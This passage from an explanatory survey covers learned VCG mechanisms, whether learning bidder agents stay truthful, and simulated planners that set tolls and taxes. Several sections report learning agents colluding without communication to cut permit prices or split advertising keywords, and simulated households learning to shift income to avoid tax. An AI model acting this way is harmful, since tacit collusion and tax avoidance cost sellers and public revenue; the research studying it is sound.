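Regret in this setting is the shortfall relative to a VCG mechanism run with full knowledge of the environment from the start. It is measured separately for social welfare, the designer's utility and the agents' combined utility. Payments between the agents and the designer cancel in social welfare, so welfare regret is the sum of the other two. Overcharging the agents therefore lowers the designer's regret and raises the agents' regret by the same amount.

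A rough calculation shows how these quantities grow. Each of the $K$ exploration episodes may cost a fixed amount, because the designer is not trying to do well in them. Afterwards, the estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt K$, and that error recurs in each of the remaining episodes. The total is of order

$$K+\frac{T}{\sqrt K},$$

which is smallest when $K$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the total is then of order $T^{2/3}$ too. With a million episodes and constants ignored, the regret is 10,000, or 1% of a unit of reward per episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a square-root rate, which would give 1,000, or 0.1%. To bring the average down to 0.1% at the slower rate, the designer would need a billion episodes.

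Lyu, Meng and colleagues prove upper bounds of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, on all three regrets. Using the later data as well reduces the welfare lost in the second phase to order $\sqrt T$, but it cannot recover the welfare already lost to exploration. Their lower bound matches in $T$, but not in the number of agents, the number of features or the episode length. It applies to the largest of the three regrets, with the welfare regret multiplied by the number of agents. No algorithm can therefore keep all three below order $T^{2/3}$ in every such environment, even if all the agents are honest. A designer willing to charge the wrong prices could learn to maximise welfare faster.

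The lower bound builds on a simpler problem without states. In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) study a designer that makes the same kind of allocation every round for agents who don't know their own values. Buyers of cloud computing or online advertising, for example, may learn what an allocation is worth only by using it. "Bandit feedback" means that the agents report, with some noise, only on the allocation they received. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that the combined regret must be at least of order $T^{2/3}$ even with truthful reports, so neither changing states nor lies cause the slow rate. Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, matches the bound up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors.

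VCG-Learn estimates prices by trying all the options equally often. This can fail badly in an environment with states. If reaching a state requires choosing the right one of two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will reach it about once in a million attempts. Reward-free exploration avoids this by planning how to reach unfamiliar states.

Agents may also find it hard to express their experience as a number. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* replaces numerical reports with comparisons. The designer chooses the most informative questions about which options an agent prefers, estimates the agent's costs from the answers, and computes VCG payments from those estimates. For a single decision, the mechanism is truthful, efficient and individually rational up to an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ questions per agent. For repeated decisions,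 the regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

More specific auctions can improve on this rate. Ai, Lyu and colleagues, in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design*, use the structure of the second-price auction to avoid a pure exploration phase. They reach a square-root rate without assuming that bidders are truthful, but their regret measures only the seller's revenue.

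### What asymptotic truthfulness allows

With estimated prices, the VCG proof that honesty is optimal no longer holds exactly. Let $U_i(T)$ be agent $i$'s total utility over $T$ episodes if it is truthful, and $\tilde U_i(T)$ its total if it follows some other reporting strategy. A mechanism is asymptotically truthful if

$$\tilde U_i(T)-U_i(T)=o(T),$$

which means that any gain from lying grows more slowly than $T$. Lyu, Meng and colleagues require this to hold even if the other agents lie, and they show that in their mechanism the gain is at most of order $T^{2/3}$.

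The average gain from lying per episode therefore approaches zero, but the total gain may keep growing. Ignoring constants, an agent might gain 10,000 over a million episodes and 40,000 over eight million, while its average gain falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

In the machine example, such a gain could come from an error in the designer's estimates. Suppose a run of low rewards has left the estimate of B's total at 12 instead of 14. The designer then gives both slots to A, and an honest B gets nothing. If B had exaggerated enough to push the estimate above 13, it would have won both slots, paid about 13 and gained 1. As data accumulate, these errors shrink, and so does the gain from correcting them. The bound shows only that the mechanism doesn't rule out such lies, not that agents can find them. VCG-Learn has the same kind of guarantee.

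### Learning prices from old records

A designer may have records of past decisions but no opportunity to experiment. Lyu, Wang and colleagues estimate the dynamic VCG mechanism from $K$ recorded episodes. Their designer chooses its policy pessimistically, assuming the worst about actions that the records hardly cover, because it cannot try them.

Pessimism alone doesn't determine the prices. Suppose the records cover only runs in which B used both slots, and the designer knows only that a slot is worth between 0 and 10 to each agent. A pessimistic designer gives both slots to B, which is the best plan. But the records contain nothing about A, so B's price could be anything from 0 to 20. Lyu, Wang and colleagues let the designer choose whether this uncertainty lowers its own revenue or raises the agents' prices. They suggest that a public body allocating a public good should accept lower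 revenue, whereas a company seeking profit would charge the agents more.

If the records cover the relevant policies well enough, the shortfall in welfare, a truthful agent's possible loss and the possible gain from lying all shrink as $K^{-1/3}$ in the number of records $K$, so halving them takes eight times as many records. The welfare guarantee needs records that cover the best policy. The guarantees about prices and honesty also need coverage of the policies that would be best without one of the agents, which past operators, like the designer now, had little reason to run. The functions used to estimate values must be able to represent every policy's value closely, as well as the results of the intermediate calculations, but the designer doesn't need the linear features that the online method requires.

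### Markets that never restart

Many markets don't return to a starting state. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, let the market run indefinitely and measure each bidder's long-run average utility. Without restarts, two problems arise. When the seller changes its allocation policy, the market takes time to settle, and data from the transition are misleading. A dishonest bidder may also push the market into a bad state, and the market can stay there for a long time before the seller notices.

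The algorithm works in blocks of increasing length. Each block begins with a mixing phase, when the seller applies its new policy but charges no one while the market settles. The length of this phase grows only as $\log k$ in block $k$. The seller then charges the bidders during a longer phase, whose length grows roughly as $\sqrt k$. Its policy gives every action at least a small probability $\delta$ in every state, so the seller keeps exploring throughout. At the end of the block, the seller solves one optimisation problem to update the allocation and one more per bidder to update the prices.

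The guarantees depend on the strong assumption that, whatever the seller does, the market can move from any state to any other in a single step with probability at least $\alpha$, for some fixed $\alpha>0$. A market whose stock of goods takes several rounds to run down would violate this assumption. The algorithm is approximately truthful, meaning that lying brings no average gain in the long run, but only if the other bidders use fixed rules that depend on the current state and allocation. The result does not cover bidders that adjust their reports as they learn. Approximate individual rationality holds whatever the other bidders do.

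The regret has a term of order $\epsilon T$ and a term of order $T^{2/3}$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss per round the seller accepts to keep exploring. Average regret therefore approaches a small constant instead of zero. Leon and Etesami state that a seller who knows $T$ in advance can set $\epsilon$ to about $T^{-1/3}$ and recover the $T^{2/3}$ rate. But the $T^{2/3}$ term also contains a factor of $\delta^{-1/3}$, and a smaller $\epsilon$ generally requires a smaller $\delta$. If the two shrink in proportion, the bound becomes $T^{7/9}$. For a million rounds, that is about 46,000 instead of 10,000.

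### Paying for honest labels

Outside auctions, a designer may want to collect information that it cannot check, such as labels for images. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* studies agents who can make the effort to look at an image, guess without looking, or lie. The designer rewards each agent based on how its report compares with another agent's. To find the smallest reward that makes agents look and report truthfully, the designer needs to know their beliefs, meaning the probability each agent assigns to the other's report given its own observation.

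In the paper's example, an image shows a cat or a tiger with equal probability, two agents each identify it correctly 90% of the time, and looking costs 0.1. After looking, an agent expects the other to agree with probability 0.82. A reward of 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement gives an honest agent $(0.82-0.18)\times 5/32=0.1$, which just covers its cost. If the agents are only 80% accurate, the same rule yields about 0.056, which is less than the cost of looking. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give an honest agent a net gain of 0.26 even at 80% accuracy, but at much greater expense to the designer.

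The algorithm, DRAM, starts with a safety margin and reduces it as the designer learns. In a warm-up phase, the designer buys true labels from an outside expert and pays the agents for matching them. DRAM then runs in epochs that double in length. Before each epoch, it re-estimates how the agents' reports are related and calculates rewards that would keep the agents honest under any beliefs close to the estimate. With high probability, reporting honestly is each agent's best response in every round if the others do the same. With $N$ agents, the total paid above the cost of looking is of order $N\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound matches this.

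This designer avoids the $T^{2/3}$ rate because honest reports are equally informative whatever rewards it has set, so it never has to run a worse mechanism to learn. The designer of the machine auction, by contrast, must give A some slots that should go to B.

The guarantee assumes that the agents' skills don't change, that their observations are sufficiently informative about one another, and that true labels are available at first. It also assumes that the agents care only about the current round's reward. The designer computes later rewards from earlier reports, so an agent that looked ahead might lie now to increase its later rewards.

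In 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds, with three agents and three labels, no deviation from honesty would have been profitable. The simulated agents always told the truth, however, and the test calculated what they would have earned otherwise. The warm-up phase was also long, at roughly 100,000 rounds, although in theory it grows only as $\log\log T$. At the simulation's price of 3 per true label, the labels for this phase cost about 300,000, a third of the 900,000 needed to cover the agents' own costs over the whole run.

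### Should the designer or the agents learn?

In all these algorithms, the designer does the learning. Ng and colleagues note that if the agents learn under fixed VCG rules instead, someone still has to arrange for exploration.

On the machine, that is a problem for A. If A learns alone, it has to outbid B to try both slots, which means a VCG payment of 14. Once A is fairly sure that the pair is worth less than that to it, it has no reason to try again. But A's report determines B's price, so any error left in A's estimate continues to affect what B pays. A designer that does the learning can let A use the machine for free and apply the results to everyone's prices.

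Pooling the data also has drawbacks. Any false report enters the model that sets every agent's allocation and payment, while an agent that learns for itself knows what rewards it received. The designer appears to need all the agents to have the same horizon.

When the agents share a horizon and the designer can explore without charging, there is a strong case for having the designer do the learning, because accurate prices require data that no single agent has much reason to collect. When horizons differ, the algorithms described here don't apply without modification, and the agents have to do at least some of the learning.

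## Whether truthfulness survives when learning agents make the reports

If the agents do the learning, the designer can fix a truthful mechanism, such as a second-price auction, and let them discover how to bid. The argument for expecting them to learn to tell the truth is that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, so no other report ever earns more, and learning algorithms move towards whatever earns most.

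This argument depends on three assumptions. An agent must be able to find out what other reports would have earned, although many learners see only the payoff of the report they made. A truthful report must sometimes earn strictly more than the alternatives, but in a second-price auction all losing bids earn zero. And if a person uses a program to bid, they must have told it what the item is really worth to them.

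### Why a losing bidder stops learning

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each declare a value to a bidding agent. The agents then play a long series of second-price auctions for identical items, never bidding above the declared value. Each agent uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that keeps a weight for every possible bid and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, the algorithm adjusts every weight according to what that bid would have earned, so the agents also see the payoffs of bids they didn't make.

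Suppose one user declares a value of 1 and the other 0.5. If both agents bid these values, the first user's agent wins and pays 0.5. In the simulations, that agent wins almost every auction but pays only about 0.27 on average.

At first, both agents bid almost at random. The stronger agent soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win and that lower ones sometimes lose. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the expected number of times it bids below 0.5 is bounded by a constant, however long the series. Once it stops making those low bids, the weaker agent loses whatever it bids. All the weaker agent's bids then earn zero, so their weights stop changing, and it goes on choosing bids between 0 and 0.5 in the proportions it had when it last won. Those bids set the price, which would average 0.25 if they were evenly spread. The average is slightly higher because the weaker agent's few early wins came mostly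 from its higher bids.

Both agents have low regret, since no fixed bid would have earned either one noticeably more. Truthful bidding is one Nash equilibrium of this auction, but there are many others, in which the stronger agent bids above 0.5 and the weaker one bids anything up to 0.5. Low regret doesn't favour the truthful equilibrium over the others.

The outcome depends on how fast each agent learns. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions. Unless the runner-up learns faster than the winner, its average bid stays below its value. If it is sufficiently faster, it comes to bid its value in many of these auctions, while the winner still makes enough low bids for it to learn from. The problem also depends on values staying the same from round to round. Earlier work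 found that learners bid truthfully in second-price auctions when their values are redrawn every round, because each then sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

### Lying to one's own agent

The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival's agent has been told 0.5. If the user is honest, the agent always loses. If the user declares a value of 1, the agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 each time. The item then goes to the user who values it less. A bigger lie earns more because an agent with a higher declared value makes fewer low bids at the start, which gives the rival's agent less chance to learn that its higher bids are better.

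In what Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game, users choose what to declare, and their payoffs are the long-run averages that their agents achieve, calculated with the users' true values. In the second-price auction, this game has many equilibria, in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other can declare almost anything below a certain ceiling. The theory therefore gives no definite prediction of the seller's revenue.

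The proof that truth-telling is optimal in a single auction holds the other reports fixed. In a long series of auctions, a rival's later bids depend on what the user's agent did earlier, which the user can exploit. In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user can gain by lying to their agent even when they have a strictly dominant strategy. In one two-player game, a user whose agent plays its dominant action earns 2. By misstating one payoff, the user can make the agent randomise between its two actions. The other agent changes its response, and the user's true payoff rises to almost 3.5.

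A similar incentive appears in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. When both firms declare this cost honestly, their agents settle on outputs that give each firm a profit of 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm can do the same, and in the meta-game's equilibrium both declare a cost of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

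### Why first-price auctions can do better

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so truthful bidding earns nothing. But with learning agents, this format can give users a better reason to be honest.

Suppose the declared values are again 1 and 0.5. The stronger agent wins with a bid of either 0.6 or 0.9 but pays more at 0.9, so it learns to lower its bid. If it goes well below 0.5, the weaker agent can win at a profit, and it learns to bid higher. The bids settle near 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a bid whose past total is clearly worse than another's, provided that the long-run distribution of bids converges. The winner then pays roughly the lower declared value, so for the users this works like a truthful second-price auction. The user who values the item at 0.4 can still win by declaring 1, but would pay about 0.5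 and lose 0.1.

Low regret alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two bidders each value an item at 1, and their agents always bid the same amount as each other, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each agent wins half the time and earns about 0.271 per auction. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the auctions and earn slightly under 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. Neither agent has any regret, yet the seller receives 0.46 on average instead of about 1.

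The result also assumes that each user's value stays the same. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) considers values that are redrawn for every auction. Earlier work showed that, in this setting, a user can gain by misreporting to any mean-based agent. A seller who knows the buyer uses such an agent can also exploit it by starting with a high minimum price and gradually lowering the price.

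Kumar and colleagues show that online gradient ascent avoids both problems. The agent repeatedly adjusts its distribution of bids in the direction that would have raised its last payoff, so old results don't dominate its current choice as they do in a mean-based algorithm. A user who lies to this agent gains at most on the order of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ auctions, whatever the competing bids. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million auctions, or 0.001 per auction.

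### Learners that see only their own payoffs

Unlike the agents in these results, many reinforcement learners don't observe what every bid would have earned, and they can miss a strategy even when it is strictly better in every round. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this happens in a game where two players each have 2 dollars. Each can keep the money or invest it in a shared pool, which multiplies it by 1.8 and splits the result equally.

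| | Second invests | Second keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First invests** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **First keeps** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Keeping the money earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does. Banchio and Mantegazza let two Q-learners play this game repeatedly. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses at random, and it updates only the estimate of the action it took.

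While both agents invest, an agent that occasionally tries keeping earns 3.8, so its estimate for keeping rises. Eventually one agent switches to keeping. The other then earns only 1.8 from investing, so it switches too. Now both earn 2, and their estimates for keeping fall. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time. Neither has invested alone for long enough to learn how little that earns. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' errors "spontaneous coupling". The coupling requires no threats and no memory of the other agent's moves.

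More experimentation breaks the cycle, but the agents need a lot of it. In a continuous-time approximation where both agents start with the same estimates, they must choose at random about two-thirds of the time to be certain of settling on keeping, whereas researchers typically use 10% or less.

Cooperation benefits the two players here, but in an auction it may come at the seller's expense. In another experiment, two advertisers' agents decide which of three search keywords to bid on. Each advertiser's brand has its own keyword, and the third is neutral. The agents always bid their true values, so bidding on all three is a dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 runs, they nevertheless learned not to bid on each other's brand keywords. Splitting the market earns each advertiser 0.6 per round on average, compared with 0.3 if both bid on everything.

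### Telling agents what other reports would have earned

Banchio and Mantegazza trace the failure to uneven learning, in which an agent learns quickly about the actions it takes often and slowly about the others. They prove that an agent that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns a dominant strategy. One way to equalize the rates is to tell the agent after each round what every other action would have earned.

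A designer could do this by publishing all the reports, but that might help the agents collude. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it is enough to give each agent a menu of the outcomes it could have obtained and their prices, and that feedback that revealed less would not be enough. In a second-price auction, the menu is a single number, the lowest bid that would have won. Google already gives bidders this number in its display advertising auctions. In the machine example from earlier sections, A's menu would list a VCG price for each slot and for the pair. Each price is higher than A's value for that option, so A could see that no false report would have helped.

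Menus don't solve the problem that Kolumbus and Nisan found, because their agents already have the information that menus provide. All of the weaker agent's bids would have earned zero, so this information cannot break the tie between them. When the truth is only weakly dominant, as in a second-price auction, Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem requires the rivals to keep trying all their possible reports. The stronger agent stops making low bids, so this condition fails.

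### Making the truth strictly better

A designer can break the tie with randomness. Suppose that in 1% of rounds the seller picks one of the two bidders at random and draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1. The chosen bidder buys the item at that price if its bid is at least as high. A bidder with value 0.5 that bids 0.5 buys at every profitable price and gains 0.125 on average when the seller picks it. If it bids 0.3, it misses the profitable prices between 0.3 and 0.5 and gains only 0.105. If it bids above 0.5, it sometimes buys at a loss. Bidding its true value is now strictly better than any other bid, whatever the rival bids.

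Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based learners converge to truthful bidding in any auction with this property. They also show that mixing in a small share of such rounds gives any truthful auction the property. That share can shrink towards zero as the series gets longer, so the allocations and prices approach those of the original auction. Each agent ends up bidding the value its user declared, whatever other users declare, so the most a user can gain by lying to their agent also shrinks towards zero.

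The seller loses revenue in random-price rounds because it sometimes sells to the wrong bidder or at a low price. With true values of 1 and 0.5, such a round brings in about 0.31 on average from honest bidders, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. With more of these rounds, the bidders would learn faster, but the seller would lose more revenue after they had learned. If the seller must use one auction throughout, its smallest possible total loss against learners with the usual learning rate is of order $T^{3/4}$, relative to a second-price auction with honest bidders.

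The seller can do better by first teaching bidders to be truthful, using an auction that makes the truth strictly best, and later switching to a second-price auction. The loss is then of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this rate. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. In the example of Kolumbus and Nisan, the seller would lose about 230,000 over the same period. The seller must choose the time of the switch in advance, because otherwise bidders could gain by influencing it.

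These finite-time results assume two bidders with fixed values, who know what every bid would have earned and never bid above their declared value. They also assume that the agents deal only with the seller.

### Agents that pay one another

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) drop that last assumption in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* and let users authorise their agents to pay other agents for particular actions. In one prisoner's dilemma, both agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. If one user's agent offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, the other agent learns to cooperate. The paying user's profit rises to almost 5/3, and the other user earns slightly more than before.

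Auctions are especially vulnerable to side payments. The weaker bidder in a second-price auction loses anyway, so even a tiny payment can be enough to make its agent bid zero. Kolumbus and colleagues show that it is not an equilibrium for users to refuse to make payments, and that in some equilibria the seller's revenue vanishes in the long run. This holds for any number of bidders with different values. Users also gain from side payments in first-price auctions, although with two bidders the seller keeps a small revenue.

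Random-price rounds offer little protection. In the example above, an agent with value 0.5 that always bids zero gives up 0.125 when the seller picks it, which happens in 0.5% of rounds, so it loses about 0.0006 per round. The stronger bidder saves 0.5 in almost every auction and could compensate the agent for that loss many times over.

Users can also take most of the seller's revenue without side payments. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate an auction in which two users with equal values compete for two advertising slots. The second slot brings half as many clicks as the first, and each winner pays its own bid. When both users declare their values honestly, the seller gets 31% of the total value. In the meta-game's equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible, the other declares about 54% of its true value, and the seller gets 11%.

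### The two-refinery permit auction

Ng and colleagues give an example of learned collusion in a market meant to control pollution. Two oil refineries make a profit of $0.20 per litre of fuel before paying for permits. The second emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first for the same output. With no charge or limit, each would produce 100 million litres a day, and together they would emit about 303,000 tons. The regulator caps emissions at 15,000 tons a day and sells the permits in five second-price auctions of 3,000 each.

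As a baseline, Ng and colleagues let each refinery bid greedily, offering what the current batch of permits would add to its profit. They then replace the refineries with two Q-learners. Each agent sees how many permits both have won and chooses among 170 possible bids, from zero to $8.4 million. They keep the random seed and learning parameters the same and change only the reward between runs.

| What the agents maximise | Profit after paying for permits | Average price per permit |
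|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy bidding) | $3.1 million and $5.3 million | About $750 |
| Own profit | About $9 million each | About $100 |
| Joint profit | $19.49 million together | Zero |
| Own profit, with the loser penalised by the winner's profit | About $1.6 million and zero in one sample run | Fluctuates around $550 |

When the reward is joint profit, both agents bid zero for the first batch and let a random draw decide the winner. They take turns with the second batch, and the remaining batches always go to the same refineries in the same order, all without the agents exchanging messages. But collusion is the correct solution under this reward, because any payment to the regulator reduces joint profit. The zero price therefore shows that the algorithm can solve the problem, but it isn't evidence that competing agents would choose to collude.

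When each agent's reward depends on beating the other, the agents bid more than the permits are worth. In the sample run, the first refinery pays $1.9 million for a third batch worth $1 million to it, because letting its rival win would have reduced its reward by $4.2 million.

The own-profit result is the most informative, because nothing in the reward favours the other refinery. But greedy bidding is a poor benchmark for the fall from $750 to $100. It is truthful about each batch on its own but ignores how winning one affects the value of the next, as in the separate auctions for the machine's two slots. By Ng and colleagues' production figures, a single VCG auction for all five batches would charge the first refinery about $2.1 million and the second about $1.4 million, or around $240 per permit. The learned price is less than half of that, but most of the fall from $750 could come from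 better planning instead of collusion.

The experiment shows that two simple learners can reach very low prices without communicating. It used one random seed, one algorithm and two bidders, so it can't show how often this would happen or whether it would still happen with a third refinery. The cap holds at any permit price, so in this case collusion reduces public revenue but doesn't increase pollution.

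### Language models as bidders

Recent experiments use language models as bidders. These models can read the rules and reason about them before seeing any payoffs, so their mistakes may have different causes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares sealed second-price auctions with ascending ones, in which the price rises step by step and a bidder only decides whether to stay in. It also tests a version of the second-price instructions that describes the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. This is the same idea as a menu, but the bidder reads it before bidding.

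Truthful bidding can depend as much on the model as on the rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two open-weight models each completed 30 trials of the same strategy-proof mechanism, with a true value of 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder in all 60 trials, so checking only the allocation would not have revealed the difference. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because the software recorded the first number in each reply, which was often part of the model's reasoning, instead of the final bid.

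## Planners that set taxes and rewards for simulated learners

A designer that can see what agents do may not need their reports, because it can change their rewards, wait for their behaviour to adjust, and keep the change if the outcome improves. Doing this to real taxpayers or commuters would be slow and sometimes harmful, so researchers have mostly worked in simulation, with reinforcement learners in place of people.

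### Two loops

This approach is two-level learning. An outer loop, in which the designer learns rules, runs around an inner loop, in which the agents learn to respond:

1. The designer chooses a rule $w$, such as a toll or a set of tax rates.
2. Simulated agents learn under that rule, each maximising its own reward, until their behaviour settles.
3. The designer scores the outcome.
4. The designer uses the scores so far to choose another rule, and the agents learn again.

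If the agents always settle on a Nash equilibrium, the designer's problem is

$$\max_{w}\;J(w,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\mathrm{NE}(w),$$

where $J$ is the designer's score, $\pi$ the agents' joint policy, and $\mathrm{NE}(w)$ the set of equilibria under rule $w$. Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem.

At the shared well, $w$ could be a charge for each extra use, and the score could be social welfare excluding payments. Both simulated agents learn to overuse the well when the charge is 1 or 2, giving a score of −4, but learn not to when the charge is 4, giving a score of 0. The designer finds a charge that prevents overuse without asking anyone what extra use is worth to them.

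However, someone has to write the value of 3 into the simulated agents' rewards. If extra use is really worth 6 to the agents, a charge of 4 will not stop them. Under VCG, the agents report these values, whereas two-level learning needs them, or a good estimate, before it starts.

### Tolls found by trial and error

The loops are fully nested in the method of Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*. Their designer adds an incentive $\Theta$ to each agent's own reward and maximises

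$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[R_D-\lambda\Psi\big],$$

where $R_D$ measures the outcome, $\Psi$ is the total of all incentives, and $\lambda$ sets how much the designer minds paying them. Tolls count as negative incentives, so the designer pays out no more than it collects if $\Psi\le 0$.

Each trial of a rule requires a complete training run, so the designer uses Bayesian optimisation to limit the number of trials. This method estimates the scores of untried rules and the uncertainty of each estimate, then tries the rule with the largest expected improvement.

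The theory covers only potential games. These games have a single function $\Phi$ such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. An agent that improves its own value therefore also raises $\Phi$, which helps learning to settle. Many models of traffic congestion have this structure.

Mguni and colleagues also argue that a small change in the incentives causes only a small change in the equilibrium, and their convergence result relies on this. The well is a counterexample, because it is a potential game in which both agents switch from overuse to restraint as the charge passes 3. A designer that tries a wide range of charges can still find a good one, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

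Two experiments used only simulated agents. The first modelled part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. The designer set tolls that depended on traffic, to spread vehicles evenly over certain roads. After 150 trials it had settled on tolls for three roads, and the travellers' total welfare was much higher than without tolls. The second had 2,000 agents that crowded into desirable places, much as freelance taxi drivers do. The designer learned location-dependent rewards that made the agents' distribution almost match a target. Each agent responded to the density of the crowd instead of to every other agent, which made the problem manageable.

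### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applied two-level learning to income tax. Its designer, the "social planner", sets taxes for 4 or 10 agents in a grid world called Gather-Trade-Build. The agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Agents gain utility from coins, with diminishing returns, and lose it through effort.

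Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year every agent receives an equal share of the revenue. The designer sees incomes and trades but not skills. The agents cannot hide income or leave.

In some runs the designer maximised equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If two agents end up with 30 and 10 coins, equality is 0.5 and the score is $0.5\times 40=20$. If a tax makes them work a little less but leaves them with 18 coins each, the score rises to 36. In other runs the designer maximised average utility, with more weight on agents with low incomes.

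The agents and the tax designer learned at the same time, which made training unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The agents first learned with a small penalty for labour, then with a larger one, and then under random taxes, so they had experienced many tax schedules before the designer began to optimise. When the designer started too early, it failed to improve, partly because the agents' unskilled behaviour distorted its scores.

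The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax (their elasticity). In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the learned taxes closely matched it. On one Gather-Trade-Build map with four agents, they beat the formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

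The comparison was fair because the formula used whichever elasticity gave the best result. That elasticity was about 3, although a standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87. The formula assumes that one agent's response to tax doesn't affect the others, but in this economy it does. When the tax on the best builder rises, the builder buys less wood and stone, so prices fall and the gatherers earn less.

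The agents also learned to avoid tax. The designer had set its highest rates on middle incomes, which rewards uneven earnings. For example, if income up to 40 coins is tax-free, income from 40 to 160 is taxed at 60%, and anything above that is taxed at 20%, an agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays 144 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 104. High earners learned to shift income between years in this way. They did not do so under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, in which rates only rise with income. Avoidance reduced the designer's revenue, but the learned taxes still raised more than the alternatives.

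*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a later, larger simulated economy, built in 2024 with ten thousand households and calibrated to US data. Seven multi-agent learning algorithms all produced higher welfare in it than the classical baselines did, and the households again learned to avoid tax.

### Counting the learning period

A designer that scores only settled behaviour ignores what happens on the way. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, add up the designer's returns over the agents' whole learning period. In the inner loop, agents start from random policies and take a fixed number of learning steps under a fixed rule. The designer then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that would have raised its total:

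$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{t}R_D(\theta,\pi_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the agents' joint policy after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the designer's step size. Since each $\pi_t$ depends on $\theta$, this takes into account how the rule influences what the agents learn. If the designer can't see inside the agents, it can instead try many slightly altered versions of its rule and move towards those that did well.

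Balaguer and colleagues first tested the method in 12 two-player games, where the "designer" was one of the players and pursued its own return. The method matched the best of several well-known strategies in 11 games and clearly beat them all in the prisoner's dilemma.

They then had the designer divide a common pool among four agents. The agents receive unequal endowments, and each decides what fraction to contribute. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the designer divides it to maximise the agents' total welfare. If the designer divides the pool equally, each coin returns only 0.4 to the agent who contributed it, so self-interested agents contribute nothing. If it divides the pool in proportion to contributions, each coin returns 1.6, so agents do best by contributing everything.

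The proportional rule therefore already leads to the highest possible total once agents have learned. The learned rule still did better over ten learning steps, so with artificial agents its advantage must come from getting them to contribute sooner.

The learned rule also outperformed the alternatives when 236 groups of four people played for real money. But many participants dropped out, and the software replaced their choices with random ones. The analysis discarded these random choices, which made up 39% of all responses. The people who remained had still played alongside them, which may have affected their own choices.

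### Competing governments

Each of these designers has its agents to itself. In May 2026, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, studied several governments, each with 100 households, that compete for capital. A government that taxes capital more heavily than the average loses some of it to the others:

$$\text{change in capital}=-\phi\,(\tau-\bar\tau)\,K.$$

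Here $K$ is the government's capital, $\tau$ its tax rate, $\bar\tau$ the average rate, and $\phi$ the mobility of capital. With $\phi=1$, a rate 5 percentage points above the average drives away 5% of the capital each year. The outer level is now a game too, because each government's best tax rate depends on the rates the others set.

To keep training stable, each government holds its policy fixed for ten simulated years while its households adapt. Households start learning before governments do, and capital becomes mobile gradually.

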